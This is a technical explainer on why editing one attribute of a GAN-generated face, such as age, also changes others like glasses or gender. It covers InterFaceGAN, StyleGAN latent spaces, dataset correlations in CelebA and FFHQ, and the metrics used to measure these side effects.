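# Why editing one attribute of a generated face changes others: correlated side effects in the latent spaces of face GANs

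## Face generators, latent codes and the side effect to be explained

A face GAN is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic portrait of a person who does not exist. Changing the code changes the portrait, so one can edit a face by looking for a change to the code that alters a single visible property, or attribute, such as age or expression, and leaves the rest of the face alone. In practice, other attributes often change too. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) moved the codes of generated faces in a direction that makes people look older, and one of the faces gained glasses as it aged. With a different generator, the same kind of edit made a face look more male.

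In such an edit, age is the target attribute and the glasses are a side effect, meaning a change in any other attribute. Entanglement is the general tendency for editing one attribute to change another. Most of the founding experiments on entanglement date from 2019 to 2023 and use two generators from 2017 and 2018, so their results may not carry over to later image generators.

### How a GAN learns to make faces

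A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator turns a latent code into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) explains that it is generally impractical to write a function by hand that checks whether generated images are distributed like the training photographs, so the discriminator learns to do this instead. Both networks are differentiable, so the discriminator's output also provides a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the generator to improve its images. The discriminator is not needed after training.

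Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained a face GAN in order to audit a smile detector. Apart from a term that stabilises training, their objective was

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $z$ is a random code, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from $z$, and $D$ is the discriminator's score, which should be high for photographs. Training adjusts $D$ to widen the gap between the average scores of photographs and generated images, and adjusts $G$ to narrow it.

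This objective contains no attribute labels, so nothing in training marks age and glasses as separate properties. The generator is trained only to make its output as a whole resemble the photographs as a whole, including how often properties occur together. If old faces in the photographs wear glasses more often than young ones, a generator whose old faces never wore them would produce output that is easy to distinguish from the photographs. However, Karras and colleagues note that GANs tend to capture only a subset of the variation in their training data, so a combination that is rare in the photographs may be even rarer in the output, or absent.

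### Editing by adding a vector

After training, the generator is a fixed function: the same code always gives the same face. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, write it as $g: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}$, from the space of codes to the space of images, and define an edit as

$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n$$

The attribute direction $n$ is a unit vector with as many entries as the code. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit, and its sign determines whether the face gets older (positive) or younger (negative). Comparing $g(z)$ with $g(z + \alpha n)$ shows what the edit changed. Researchers usually find $n$ by scoring many generated faces with an attribute classifier, a network that rates an image for an attribute, and fitting a direction to the scores.

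The entries of $z$ are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance one, so a random code's position along any unit direction is also Gaussian with variance one. A step of $\alpha = 3$ therefore moves a code from the middle of the age direction to a point that only about one random code in 740 lies beyond. Shen and colleagues limited $\alpha$ to 5 in their 2019 experiments. Beyond that, the edited images no longer looked like the same person.

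The codes in the main models have 512 entries, and adding $\alpha n$ generally changes all of them a little. Every part of the face depends on these entries and none are reserved for age, so the formula alone gives no reason to expect that only age will change.

### PGGAN, StyleGAN and the spaces Z and W

The older of the two generators is PGGAN, the "progressive growing" GAN that Karras and his colleagues at Nvidia published in 2017. Training starts with 4×4-pixel images and adds layers until the network produces 1024×1024 images, so the network learns the large-scale structure of a face before the fine detail. PGGAN has a single latent space, Z, and the latent code enters only at the first layer. PGGAN rescales each code to lie on a 512-dimensional hypersphere. This makes little difference to the Gaussian picture above, because random vectors with that many entries all have nearly the same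 length.

A year later, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Its image-making network starts from a learned constant instead of taking the code $z$ as input to its first layer. A separate eight-layer mapping network converts $z$ into a second code $w$, also of 512 numbers. The space of all $w$ is called W. All 18 layers of the image-making network receive $w$, which sets the strength and offset of each feature map. An editor can therefore change a StyleGAN face by adding a vector to either $z$ or $w$.

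The argument for having a W space is also the earliest account of why side effects might arise. Karras and colleagues imagine a training set that varies in masculinity and hair length but contains no long-haired men. The codes in Z follow a fixed Gaussian distribution with no gaps, and every code has to produce a plausible face. The generator must therefore warp the mapping from codes to faces so that no code produces a long-haired man. On this account, moving in a straight line through Z from a short-haired man toward longer hair also makes the face more feminine. The distribution of codes in W is not fixed in advance, so the mapping network can leave a gap where the long-haired men would be, and the directions for the two features can stay straight.

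Their measurements support part of this. For each of 40 attributes, they fitted a flat boundary through the latent space and measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained once they knew which side of the boundary a code was on. The combined score for all the attributes, where lower is better, was 9.88 in Z for a style-based generator without a mapping network and 3.79 in W for the full StyleGAN. So flat boundaries separate faces by attribute more cleanly in W, but the score does not measure whether crossing one boundary leaves the other attributes unchanged.

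### The photographs and their labels

PGGAN's training faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with more than eight million attribute labels. Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) for research on recognising attributes. According to *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017), it holds about 200,000 images of about 10,000 people, each image with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. That is about twenty images per person, so CelebA has far fewer independent faces than images.

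The originals were too uneven for high-resolution work. For PGGAN, Karras and colleagues removed compression artefacts from all 202,599 images, sharpened and cropped them, ranked them by an automatic measure of image quality and kept the best 30,000 as CelebA-HQ. The ranking depended on the spread of spatial frequencies, not on who was in the picture. But if sharp photographs differ from blurry ones in the age or dress of their subjects, discarding about six images in seven will also have changed the mix of attributes.

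StyleGAN's best-known face model was trained on FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ), 70,000 images that Karras and colleagues collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They used only permissively licensed pictures, aligned and cropped them automatically, and paid crowd workers to remove statues and paintings. FFHQ varies much more in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ and covers glasses and hats far better. Karras and colleagues acknowledge that it also inherits all the biases of Flickr.

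CelebA's labels matter even for FFHQ, because Shen and colleagues used attribute classifiers trained on them for both generators. Denton and colleagues object that every label is binary, while age, hair colour and nose size vary continuously. They exempt only earrings, hats, necklaces and neckties, though glasses would seem to belong on that list too. They also note that labels such as Attractive and Chubby involve value judgements, and that the line between yes and no depends on the annotators and their instructions. CelebA's age label is Young, so an edit towards "old" is an edit away from whatever the annotators counted as young. The Male label treats gender as binary and visible in a face, so Denton and colleagues declined to build edits on it. In what follows, "gender" means only the label that an annotator or classifier assigned.

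Many of the labels are also imbalanced. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), a classifier that always gives the more common answer beat the previous best method on Narrow Eyes and Double Chin. Male and Attractive, by contrast, are roughly balanced in the test images. Glasses are rare in CelebA-HQ, which is one reason Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces before looking for a glasses direction.

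### Which attributes go together

The clearest published figures come from those 500,000 faces, which PGGAN generated after training on CelebA-HQ. Shen and colleagues scored each face with their classifier and computed the correlation between every pair of attributes. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Older | Male | Glasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
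| Older | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Male | | | 0.47 |

Age, gender and glasses form a cluster, while smiling and the direction in which the head turns fall outside it. Head direction's correlations with the other attributes are all 0.02 or smaller in size. Within the cluster, glasses correlate more strongly with the male label than with age. The three coefficients imply a correlation of only about 0.19 between age and glasses when gender is held fixed, so gender seems to account for a good part of that link. Even the largest correlation, 0.47, accounts for only roughly a fifth of the variance.

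To see how far the generated faces reflect the training photographs, Shen and colleagues (2020) ran the same classifier over the photographs. The correlations were very close to those in the generated faces, with age, gender and glasses again strongly linked. But because one classifier scored both sets, if it rates people as older when they wear glasses, it will inflate the correlation between age and glasses in both, and the two results will still agree.

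For makeup, beards and hair length, the evidence is more qualitative. Denton and colleagues computed the correlations among all of CelebA's labels in the training photographs and found a set of attributes highly correlated with Male. Beards and heavy makeup are probably among them, since the paper describes the celebrities in the collection as showing "a very narrow range of gender expression". Smiling was also highly correlated with several other labels. This is compatible with the table above, which covers only a few of the 40 attributes and a generator trained on a filtered seventh of the images.

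In StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues reversed a face's position in W relative to the average face. The resulting "anti-face" often differed from the original in glasses, age, hair length and gender at once. This is weak evidence of entanglement, because the reversal flips all 512 coordinates and one would expect most attributes to flip with them.

### People, photographs and edits

Claims about people, photographs and edits can each be true without the others, so the fact that older people wear glasses does not by itself explain the glasses on the aged face.

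Older people need glasses more often because eyesight changes with age. In a collection of photographs, the correlation between age and glasses also depends on who gets photographed, who takes their glasses off for the camera, who uploads the result and which images survive the filters. Shen and colleagues found a link between smiling and gender in FFHQ but not in CelebA-HQ, so at least one of these collections must misrepresent how smiling and gender are related in people in general.

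The change that an edit causes is the difference between two images that one generator makes from two nearby codes, and a correlation across many faces does not determine that difference. Glasses are rare in CelebA-HQ, so most of its old faces presumably have none, and a generator trained on them can make an old face without glasses. In principle, there should be a path through the latent space from a young face without glasses to an old face without glasses. The imaginary training set without long-haired men is a harder case, because it has no examples of the face that the edit is meant to produce.

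When an edit for age also adds glasses, the cause could be the data, the generator or the way the edit was chosen. If it is the data, the same kind of generator should lose the side effect when trained on photographs in which age and glasses are unrelated. If it is the generator, two designs trained on the same photographs should differ in their side effects. If it is the choice of edit, some other direction or path through the same latent space should age the face without adding glasses. All three explanations can be partly true. The most familiar comparison in the literature, PGGAN against StyleGAN, cannot separate the first two, because Shen and colleagues used a PGGAN trained on CelebA-HQ and a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, so both the photographs and the design differed.

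## How an attribute direction is found and why it takes in correlated attributes

The age edits that added glasses or made a face look more male came from InterFaceGAN, Shen and colleagues' procedure for fitting a direction to classifier scores. The procedure finds a systematic difference between the codes of high-scoring and low-scoring faces, but it includes no test of whether a direction for one attribute also changes others.

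### Fitting a direction to scored faces

Shen and colleagues studied five attributes: age, gender, glasses, smiling and the direction in which the head turns. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on CelebA's labels for age, gender, glasses and smiling. The same network also located five landmarks on each face, which they used to work out how far the head was turned. With this classifier they found the directions for PGGAN as follows:

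1. Draw 500,000 random codes, generate a face from each, and shrink the faces to 224×224 pixels for the classifier.
2. Score every face for every attribute.
3. For each attribute, sort the faces by score and keep the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest.
4. Pick 70% of these 20,000 faces at random and fit a linear support vector machine to their latent codes, with "high" and "low" as the two classes.
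5. Take the vector perpendicular to the resulting boundary and scale it to length one. This unit normal is the attribute direction $n$.

A linear support vector machine finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of points, with a penalty for points on the wrong side. It uses only the latent codes, not the images.

The procedure keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring faces because the classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous ones, such as those of middle-aged people. It therefore needs a large sample to supply enough clear examples. The 10,000 highest scores for glasses are the top 2% of the sample, so if fewer than 2% of the faces had glasses, the "high" group would include some faces without them.

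In PGGAN's output, older faces are more often male and more often wear glasses. The 10,000 oldest-looking faces therefore differ from the 10,000 youngest-looking in gender and glasses as well as age, and the support vector machine can use any difference in the codes that helps separate the two groups.

A simpler method also takes in correlated attributes. In *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), a smile vector is the average code of smiling faces minus the average code of the rest. In the data, 42% of the people labelled male smiled, compared with 58% of the others. This fairly small gap was enough for the vector to include gender, and the bias was visible in the output of an online service that added or removed smiles in pictures.

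### How well a flat boundary separates the faces

InterFaceGAN assumes that a flat boundary can divide the latent space into, for example, an older side and a younger side. Shen and colleagues tested this by measuring the percentage of faces that fell on the correct side of the boundary, first for the 6,000 extreme faces held back from fitting and then for the 480,000 faces not extreme enough to be selected.

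| | Head direction | Smiling | Age | Gender | Glasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-back extremes | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| All other faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

"Correct" here means that the boundary agrees with the classifier. In a copy of the InterFaceGAN code on Hugging Face, a face that isn't among the extremes counts as positive if its score is above the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores in the sample. The test therefore puts every middle-aged face in one of two classes, and some of the errors in the lower row may be the classifier's.

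Glasses are rare in PGGAN's output, so always guessing "no glasses" might well give a higher accuracy than the 80.1% for glasses.

Age has the lowest accuracy on ordinary faces, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much the age direction captures. If two Gaussian quantities have correlation $r$, the chance that both lie on the same side of their averages is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

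Setting this equal to 75.3% gives a correlation of about 0.71 between a face's age score and its position along the age direction, so the direction accounts for roughly half of the variance in the age scores. The same correlation would give about 99% accuracy on the extreme faces, close to the 97.9% that Shen and colleagues measured. The high accuracies in the upper row therefore come largely from testing on extreme faces, and they can occur even when age and position are fairly loosely related.

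### Why correlated scores mean overlapping directions

To relate the directions to one another, Shen and colleagues use a linear model. A code's position along a unit normal $n$ is $n^T z$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The model treats the attribute score as proportional to this position:

$$f(g(z)) = \lambda\, n^T z$$

Here $f$ scores the generated face $g(z)$, and the positive number $\lambda$ is the rate at which the score rises along the direction. For several attributes, put the normals side by side as the columns of a matrix $N$ and the rates on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$. The list of scores is then

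$$s = \Lambda N^T z$$

The entries of $z$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, so the average of $zz^T$ is the identity matrix. The scores therefore have mean zero, and their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_s = \Lambda N^T\, \mathbb{E}[zz^T]\, N \Lambda = \Lambda N^T N \Lambda$$

For attributes $i$ and $j$, the covariance in this matrix is $\lambda_i \lambda_j\, n_i^T n_j$. The normals have length one, so the two standard deviations are $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$. Dividing the covariance by both gives the correlation:

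$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_i \lambda_j\, n_i^T n_j}{\lambda_i \lambda_j} = n_i^T n_j$$

For unit vectors, $n_i^T n_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. In this model, the correlation between two scores therefore equals the cosine of the angle between their directions, and the scores are uncorrelated only if the directions are at right angles. The score for a rare attribute such as glasses would need an added constant, because the average face clearly has no glasses, but a constant does not affect covariances. The derivation assumes that the covariance of the codes is the identity matrix. This is true in Z but not in StyleGAN's W space, where the cosine and the correlation can differ.

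*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) also describes GANs inheriting correlations from their training data. If a GAN has inherited such correlations and the attribute scores are linear in $z$, the directions for correlated attributes must overlap in Z, because the model has no other way to produce correlated scores. The overlap is then not a fitting error. The age normal is the direction that raises the age score fastest per unit of movement, and if age and glasses are correlated in the generator, moving along it also raises the glasses score. Other directions raise the age score more slowly, and some of them don't change the glasses score. Projection finds one of these.

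### The measured angles

Shen and colleagues computed the cosines between the five directions they fitted for PGGAN. The last column below repeats the score correlations from the previous section for comparison.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Angle | Correlation between scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 61° | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 68° | 0.35 |
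| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 59° | 0.47 |
| Smiling and gender | −0.10 | 96° | −0.08 |

The cosines for the other six pairs have magnitudes of at most 0.06. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.04, so these six pairs are nearly unrelated. The cosine of 0.49 between age and gender is about eleven times that typical magnitude.

The linear model therefore gets the pattern right, because the same three pairs stand out in both columns, in the same order. However, both columns come from the same classifier's scores, so comparing them cannot reveal the classifier's errors.

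In all ten pairs, the cosine is slightly larger in absolute value than the correlation. This would happen if each score also depended on something other than position along its direction, because the extra variation would weaken the correlation. But the correlation between age and gender is weakened less than expected from the accuracies. The rough calculation that gave 0.71 for age gives 0.88 for gender, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.49. If the unexplained parts of the two scores were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.71 × 0.88 × 0.49, or 0.31. The measured value is 0.42, so some of the link between age and gender in PGGAN probably lies outside these two straight directions.

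### What an age edit does to glasses and gender

Suppose an editor moves a code 3 units along the age direction. Its position along the glasses direction changes by

$$n_{\text{glasses}}^T (z + 3\, n_{\text{age}}) - n_{\text{glasses}}^T z = 3\, n_{\text{glasses}}^T n_{\text{age}} = 3 \times 0.38 = 1.14$$

For gender, the same calculation gives 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 units toward male. For smiling, it gives 0.12 units, which would be hard to see.

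Positions along any direction have a standard deviation of one across random codes, so these shifts are large. A face that starts in the middle on both attributes ends up further along the glasses direction than about 87% of random faces, and further toward male than about 93%.

The shift is the same for every face, but whether a face gains glasses depends on where it started. Suppose that one generated face in twenty has glasses, and that these are the faces more than 1.64 units along the glasses direction. An age edit of 3 units would then add glasses to about 27% of the faces that had none. The rest would also move toward glasses but stay below the threshold.

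More than half of the shift toward glasses goes together with the shift toward male. The three cosines imply weights of 0.16 for age and 0.44 for gender when predicting a code's position along the glasses direction from its positions along the other two. The 3-unit age edit contributes about 0.49 units (using the unrounded weight), and the accompanying 1.47 units of gender contribute another 0.65, for the total of 1.14. An age edit that held gender fixed would therefore shift the code much less toward glasses, even if it didn't also hold glasses fixed.

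The side effects also work in reverse, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. Moving a face 3 units toward glasses makes it 1.14 units older and 1.56 units more male. Wearing glasses does not cause aging, so an attribute direction cannot be based on cause and effect.

### A typical older face, not the same face aged

What the direction does follow is a regression line. Regression gives the best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another. When both quantities have a standard deviation of one, the slope of that line is their correlation, which here is the cosine of 0.38. So for random codes at position $t$ along the age direction, the average position along the glasses direction is

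$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, n_{\text{glasses}}^T z \;\middle|\; n_{\text{age}}^T z = t \,\right] = 0.38\, t$$

Random faces 3 units further along the age direction are therefore, on average, 1.14 units further along the glasses direction. A 3-unit age edit moves every face the same 1.14 units along the glasses direction.

The edit moves the face parallel to the regression line, so it keeps some of what is particular to that face. If the original scored 0.5 units lower for glasses than is usual for its age, the edited face will score 0.5 units lower than is usual for its new age.

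The implementation on Hugging Face moves each latent code until its position along the direction reaches a chosen value, by default between −3 and 3, rather than adding the same amount to every code. For a Gaussian code in Z, the position along the age direction is independent of the positions along all directions at right angles to it. Setting the age position to 3 and keeping everything else therefore gives the edited codes exactly the same distribution as random codes whose age position is 3.

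Glasses are therefore exactly as common among the edited faces as among the generator's own faces at that position along the age direction. The same is true of beards, hairstyles, backgrounds and anything else in the picture, labelled or not. This result requires only that the codes are Gaussian and that every edit ends at the same position along the age direction, so the scores need not be linear.

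Selecting faces that have an attribute is different from giving faces that attribute, as *CausalGAN* (2017) shows. Its generator takes labels from a second network built around a causal graph, a diagram drawn in advance of which attributes influence which. In one graph, being male influences having a moustache. Selecting generated faces with moustaches gave only men, because almost everyone with a moustache in the training data is labelled male. Switching the moustache label on, without changing the attributes that influence it, gave both men and women with moustaches, although the training data contained no women with moustaches. With this second method, the expected share of men stays at 42%, the same as in the whole dataset.

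Like the first method, an InterFaceGAN age edit in Z produces faces typical of the older part of PGGAN's sample, which are more often male and more often have glasses.

Someone who wants to edit only age will regard added glasses and a shift toward male as side effects, but only the shift toward male is clearly wrong as a picture of ageing. A faithful portrait of someone thirty years older might well include glasses, so it is not obvious that an age edit should leave them out. Ageing does not ordinarily change a person's gender, so the correlation between age and gender presumably reflects which celebrities people photographed, and at what age.

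### Directions found without labels

GANSpace and SeFa, two methods from 2020, find directions without labels or an attribute classifier, but their directions can also mix attributes. A person names what each direction does after looking at the edited images.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The random codes in Z vary equally in every direction, so this analysis would not single out any direction there. For StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2, *GANSpace* therefore drew random codes in Z, converted them to W with the mapping network, and analysed the resulting $w$ codes. To edit a face, it moved the face's $w$ code along one of the directions found, called principal components.

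In a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the component with the most variation mostly changed gender. The next one changed both head angle and gender, and a later one changed lighting, age and hairstyle. Applying a component to only some of the generator's layers reduced the unwanted changes in several of these edits. Even so, moving a face far toward male seemed to place the person in front of a microphone. Härkönen and colleagues think the generator learned associations like this from its training photographs.

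They also found that a code's positions along the different components were nearly independent of one another. One component still changed both head rotation and gender, because principal component analysis finds components only from how the codes are spread, without using what the faces look like.

Some edits also had different effects on different faces. A "wrinkles" edit aged adults but did almost nothing to a child's face, and makeup edits had little or no effect on male faces. If attribute scores were linear, adding the same vector would change the score by the same amount on every face. The linear model is therefore an approximation, and it may be a poor one for combinations of attributes that are rare in the training photographs.

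Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan concluded in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023) that GANSpace's edits "can be highly entangled". They separated the edits better with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates and does not require the directions to be at right angles.

SeFa, short for Semantic Factorization, does not even need a sample of codes. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, start from the first operation that a generator applies to its latent code, which multiplies the code by a matrix of weights $A$ and adds a constant $b$:

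$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = (Az + b) + \alpha A n$$

An edit of size $\alpha$ therefore adds $\alpha A n$ to the result, whatever the original code was. If $An$ is zero, the edit has no effect on the image. Shen and Zhou reason that the important directions are those that make $An$ longest. These are the eigenvectors of $A^T A$ with the largest eigenvalues. For StyleGAN, they stack the corresponding weights from all the layers they want to study into one matrix. The calculation takes less than a second. According to *OptGAN* (2022), SeFa is approximately principal component analysis applied to the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace applies it to the latent codes.

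SeFa tends to find directions that change the image a lot. Shen and Zhou tested their directions on PGGAN by editing 2,000 faces and measuring how the classifier's scores changed. The direction they list for gender raised the male score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09. The figures they list for the glasses direction are identical, so the two directions appear to be the same. They acknowledge that SeFa did not find a direction for glasses, and they attribute this to how little glasses change the image.

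SeFa's age direction raised the age score by 0.34 and lowered the male score by 0.25, a side effect that the correlations in the data would not predict. InterFaceGAN's age direction raised the male score by 0.35 in the same test. SeFa's result may arise because its directions are always at right angles to one another. Its gender direction combines "more male" with "older", so a direction at right angles to it that makes faces older will tend to make them less male. Both age directions belong to the same PGGAN, trained on the same photographs, so their opposite effects on the male score come from the methods used to find them.

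## How side effects are measured

Researchers usually measure what an edit changes by running an attribute classifier on the face before and after it, because the angles between attribute directions only predict side effects.

### Re-scoring

Shen and colleagues tested InterFaceGAN by re-scoring, which means measuring how much an edit changes the classifier's scores on average. If an edit moves $m$ codes by $\alpha$ along the direction for attribute $j$, the change in the score for attribute $k$ is

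$$\Delta s_k = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ f_k(g(z_i + \alpha n_j)) - f_k(g(z_i)) \right]$$

Here $f_k$ scores a face for attribute $k$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A good edit has a large $\Delta s_k$ for its target attribute and a value near zero for every other attribute.

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues repeated the test on PGGAN in *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021). They trained their own classifier on CelebA, because Shen and colleagues had not released theirs, and used it to refit InterFaceGAN's directions. They then moved 2,000 codes the same distance along each direction. Their age direction makes faces younger, so the last column below gives the change in the score for looking young.

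| Edit | Glasses | Male | Smiling | Young |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add glasses | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Make more male | 0.09 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| Add a smile | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Make younger | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.15 |

The edit that adds glasses (first row) raised the average glasses score by 0.39, but it also raised the male score by 0.34 and lowered the young score by 0.29. The side effect on gender was nearly as large as the intended change. Smiling hardly changed, as expected from its weak correlation with the other attributes.

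These figures are averages, so they hide differences between faces. A rise of 0.39 could mean that 39% of the faces gained obvious glasses and the rest gained none, or that every face became somewhat more likely to be wearing them. If an edit makes some faces smile and stops others from smiling, the two changes cancel. Re-scoring also misses changes in properties the classifier does not score, such as the background or the shape of the nose.

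### Why the side effects are lopsided

Adding glasses lowered the young score by 0.29, but making faces younger lowered the glasses score by only 0.04. Shen and colleagues had already found the same asymmetry in PGGAN, where adding glasses raised the age score a good deal but making faces older barely changed the glasses score.

The linear model cannot explain this asymmetry, because it predicts one in the opposite direction. According to the table, an edit of this size changes the glasses score by 0.39 when made along the glasses direction, and the young score by 0.15 when made along the age direction. The cosine between the two directions is 0.38 for both edits, so adding glasses should lower the young score by about 0.06 (0.15 × 0.38), and making faces younger should lower the glasses score by about 0.15 (0.39 × 0.38).

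A step along the glasses direction changed the age score almost twice as much as an equally large step along the age direction. In the linear model, no cosine between the two directions would produce this result, because the age score changes fastest along the age direction. Either the age direction was a poor fit or the scores are not linear in the latent code.

One possible reason is that the scores must lie between 0 and 1. If one face in twenty has glasses, the average glasses score is about 0.05, so making faces younger can lower it by at most that much. The measured drop of 0.04 may be close to the maximum. Similarly, if most of PGGAN's faces already look young, their young scores can fall much further than they can rise. This could explain much of Doubinsky and colleagues' result, but not the earlier one, in which the edit made faces older and the glasses score could rise freely.

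The rarity of glasses could matter there too. Suppose half of all generated faces count as old, one in twenty has glasses, and each attribute appears once a code passes a threshold. Moving every code 1 unit along the glasses direction shifts it 0.38 units along the age direction, which raises the share of old faces from 50% to about 65%. Moving every code 1 unit along the age direction shifts it just as far toward glasses, but the share of faces with glasses rises only from 5% to about 10%, because far fewer faces start just below the glasses threshold. With edits of 3 units, the two increases would be about 37 and 26 percentage points, so if this explanation is right, the asymmetry should shrink as edits get larger.

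A third possibility is that the generator responds to the code in a more complicated way. For example, a path toward old age could pass mainly through faces without glasses, even though faces with glasses tend to be old. The classifier may also be wrong, giving a higher age score to an otherwise unchanged face when glasses are added. Wrinkles are much less likely to raise the glasses score, so this error would occur mostly in one direction. Re-scoring alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

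### Comparing edits at equal strength

Any edit will have small side effects if it is weak enough, so comparing two edits by their side effects alone favours the weaker one.

The table above gives an example. Doubinsky and colleagues summarise a direction's side effects in one number by averaging the sizes of the changes in the non-target attributes. This average is 0.23 for adding glasses and 0.14 for making faces younger. The age edit nevertheless has larger side effects relative to its intended change, because it changed its target by only 0.15, compared with 0.39 for glasses. Per unit of change in the target, the averages are 0.93 for age and 0.59 for glasses. The age edit changed the male score about twice as much as the young score.

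Dividing by the change in the target is only a rough correction, because scores do not rise in proportion to the size of an edit. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) instead adjusted the size of the edit for each face until the target had changed by a set amount. They used this adjustment in a measure called attribute dependency, which they applied to a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ.

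Attribute dependency uses logits instead of scores between 0 and 1. A logit is a classifier's raw output, which can be any number, before a function converts it to a probability. This function is almost flat near the ends of the scale, so raising a logit from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.98 to 0.998, while raising it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. In an example from Wu and colleagues, making a woman's lipstick stronger changes the logit but hardly changes the probability of lipstick, which was already near 1. Re-scoring PGGAN in logits could show whether the limits at 0 and 1 cause the asymmetry between age and glasses.

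The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and score them for the 31 CelebA attributes that are neither too rare nor too common among them. Record the standard deviation $\sigma(l_i)$ of each attribute's logit.
2. Choose faces that show little or none of the target attribute, but leave out the quarter that show it least, because edits to those are less likely to look realistic.
3. For each face, search for the size of edit that changes the target's logit by a chosen fraction of its standard deviation, from a quarter up to one. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes and stops once the change is within 5% of a standard deviation of the goal.
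4. Measure how much the logit of every other attribute changed, and divide each change by that attribute's standard deviation.
5. Average the results over the same 3,000 faces for every editing method.

With $t$ for the target attribute and $k$ for the number of other attributes, the main score is

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \neq t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)} \right]$$

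The published formula has no absolute-value signs, but without them increases and decreases would cancel, and the score would understate side effects. A second score, max-AD, uses the largest change for each face instead of the mean.

The mean can hide a single serious side effect. If an edit changes glasses by a full standard deviation and leaves the other 29 attributes alone, mean-AD is only 0.03. Max-AD would show that at least one attribute had changed a lot, but not which one. Both scores also count every change outside the target as an error. An ageing edit should probably turn the hair grey and deepen the bags under the eyes. CelebA has labels for both, so a convincing ageing edit will score worse than one that leaves the hair brown.

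The results also depend on which attributes and faces a study includes. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) measured attribute dependency with classifiers for all 40 CelebA attributes, but with only about 20 to 50 positive examples of each, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

### Does it still look like the same person?

An edit can make a face look like a different person without changing any labelled attribute. To detect this, researchers use a face-recognition network, which converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers. Photographs should have similar embeddings when they show the same person but not when they show different people. Doubinsky and colleagues measure the cosine of the angle between the embeddings from before and after an edit, while Wu and colleagues measure the distance between them.

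This comparison can reveal problems that a short list of attributes would miss. When Wu and colleagues added lipstick with InterFaceGAN, the result sometimes looked like a different person. *GlassesGAN* (2022), which introduced a tool for designing glasses on a person's face, reports that InterFaceGAN, GANSpace and a third method all produced realistic glasses but significantly changed the person's identity.

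How well identity is preserved also depends heavily on the strength of the edit. In *GANalyzer*, Pourramezan Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) aged 10,000 faces from later versions of StyleGAN by different amounts. The identity score, apparently the share of faces that a recognition network still matched to the original, was 96% when the edit added 8.5 years on average, 90% at 9.7 years and 64% at 12.1 years. A method that adds 8 years would therefore seem to preserve identity much better than one that adds 12, even if the two were equally good at the same strength.

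However, a face-recognition network is poor at detecting the side effect seen in InterFaceGAN, where ageing a face also added glasses. The network has to recognise people with and without their glasses, so a well-trained one should largely ignore them, and the similarity score may stay high when an edit adds them. Real ageing changes the skin and the shape of the face, so a correct age edit should lower the score somewhat. The score is a single number and does not separate this intended change from an unwanted one.

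### Average faces

GANalyzer also includes a way to see side effects without first choosing a list of attributes. Pourramezan Fard and colleagues generated about 100,000 faces and labelled them with classifiers for expression, gender, age and race. They then averaged the latent codes of all the faces labelled old and generated a face from the average. It looked like an angry man with glasses. The average faces for "angry" and "Black" also looked male, while the one for "woman" showed no particular pattern.

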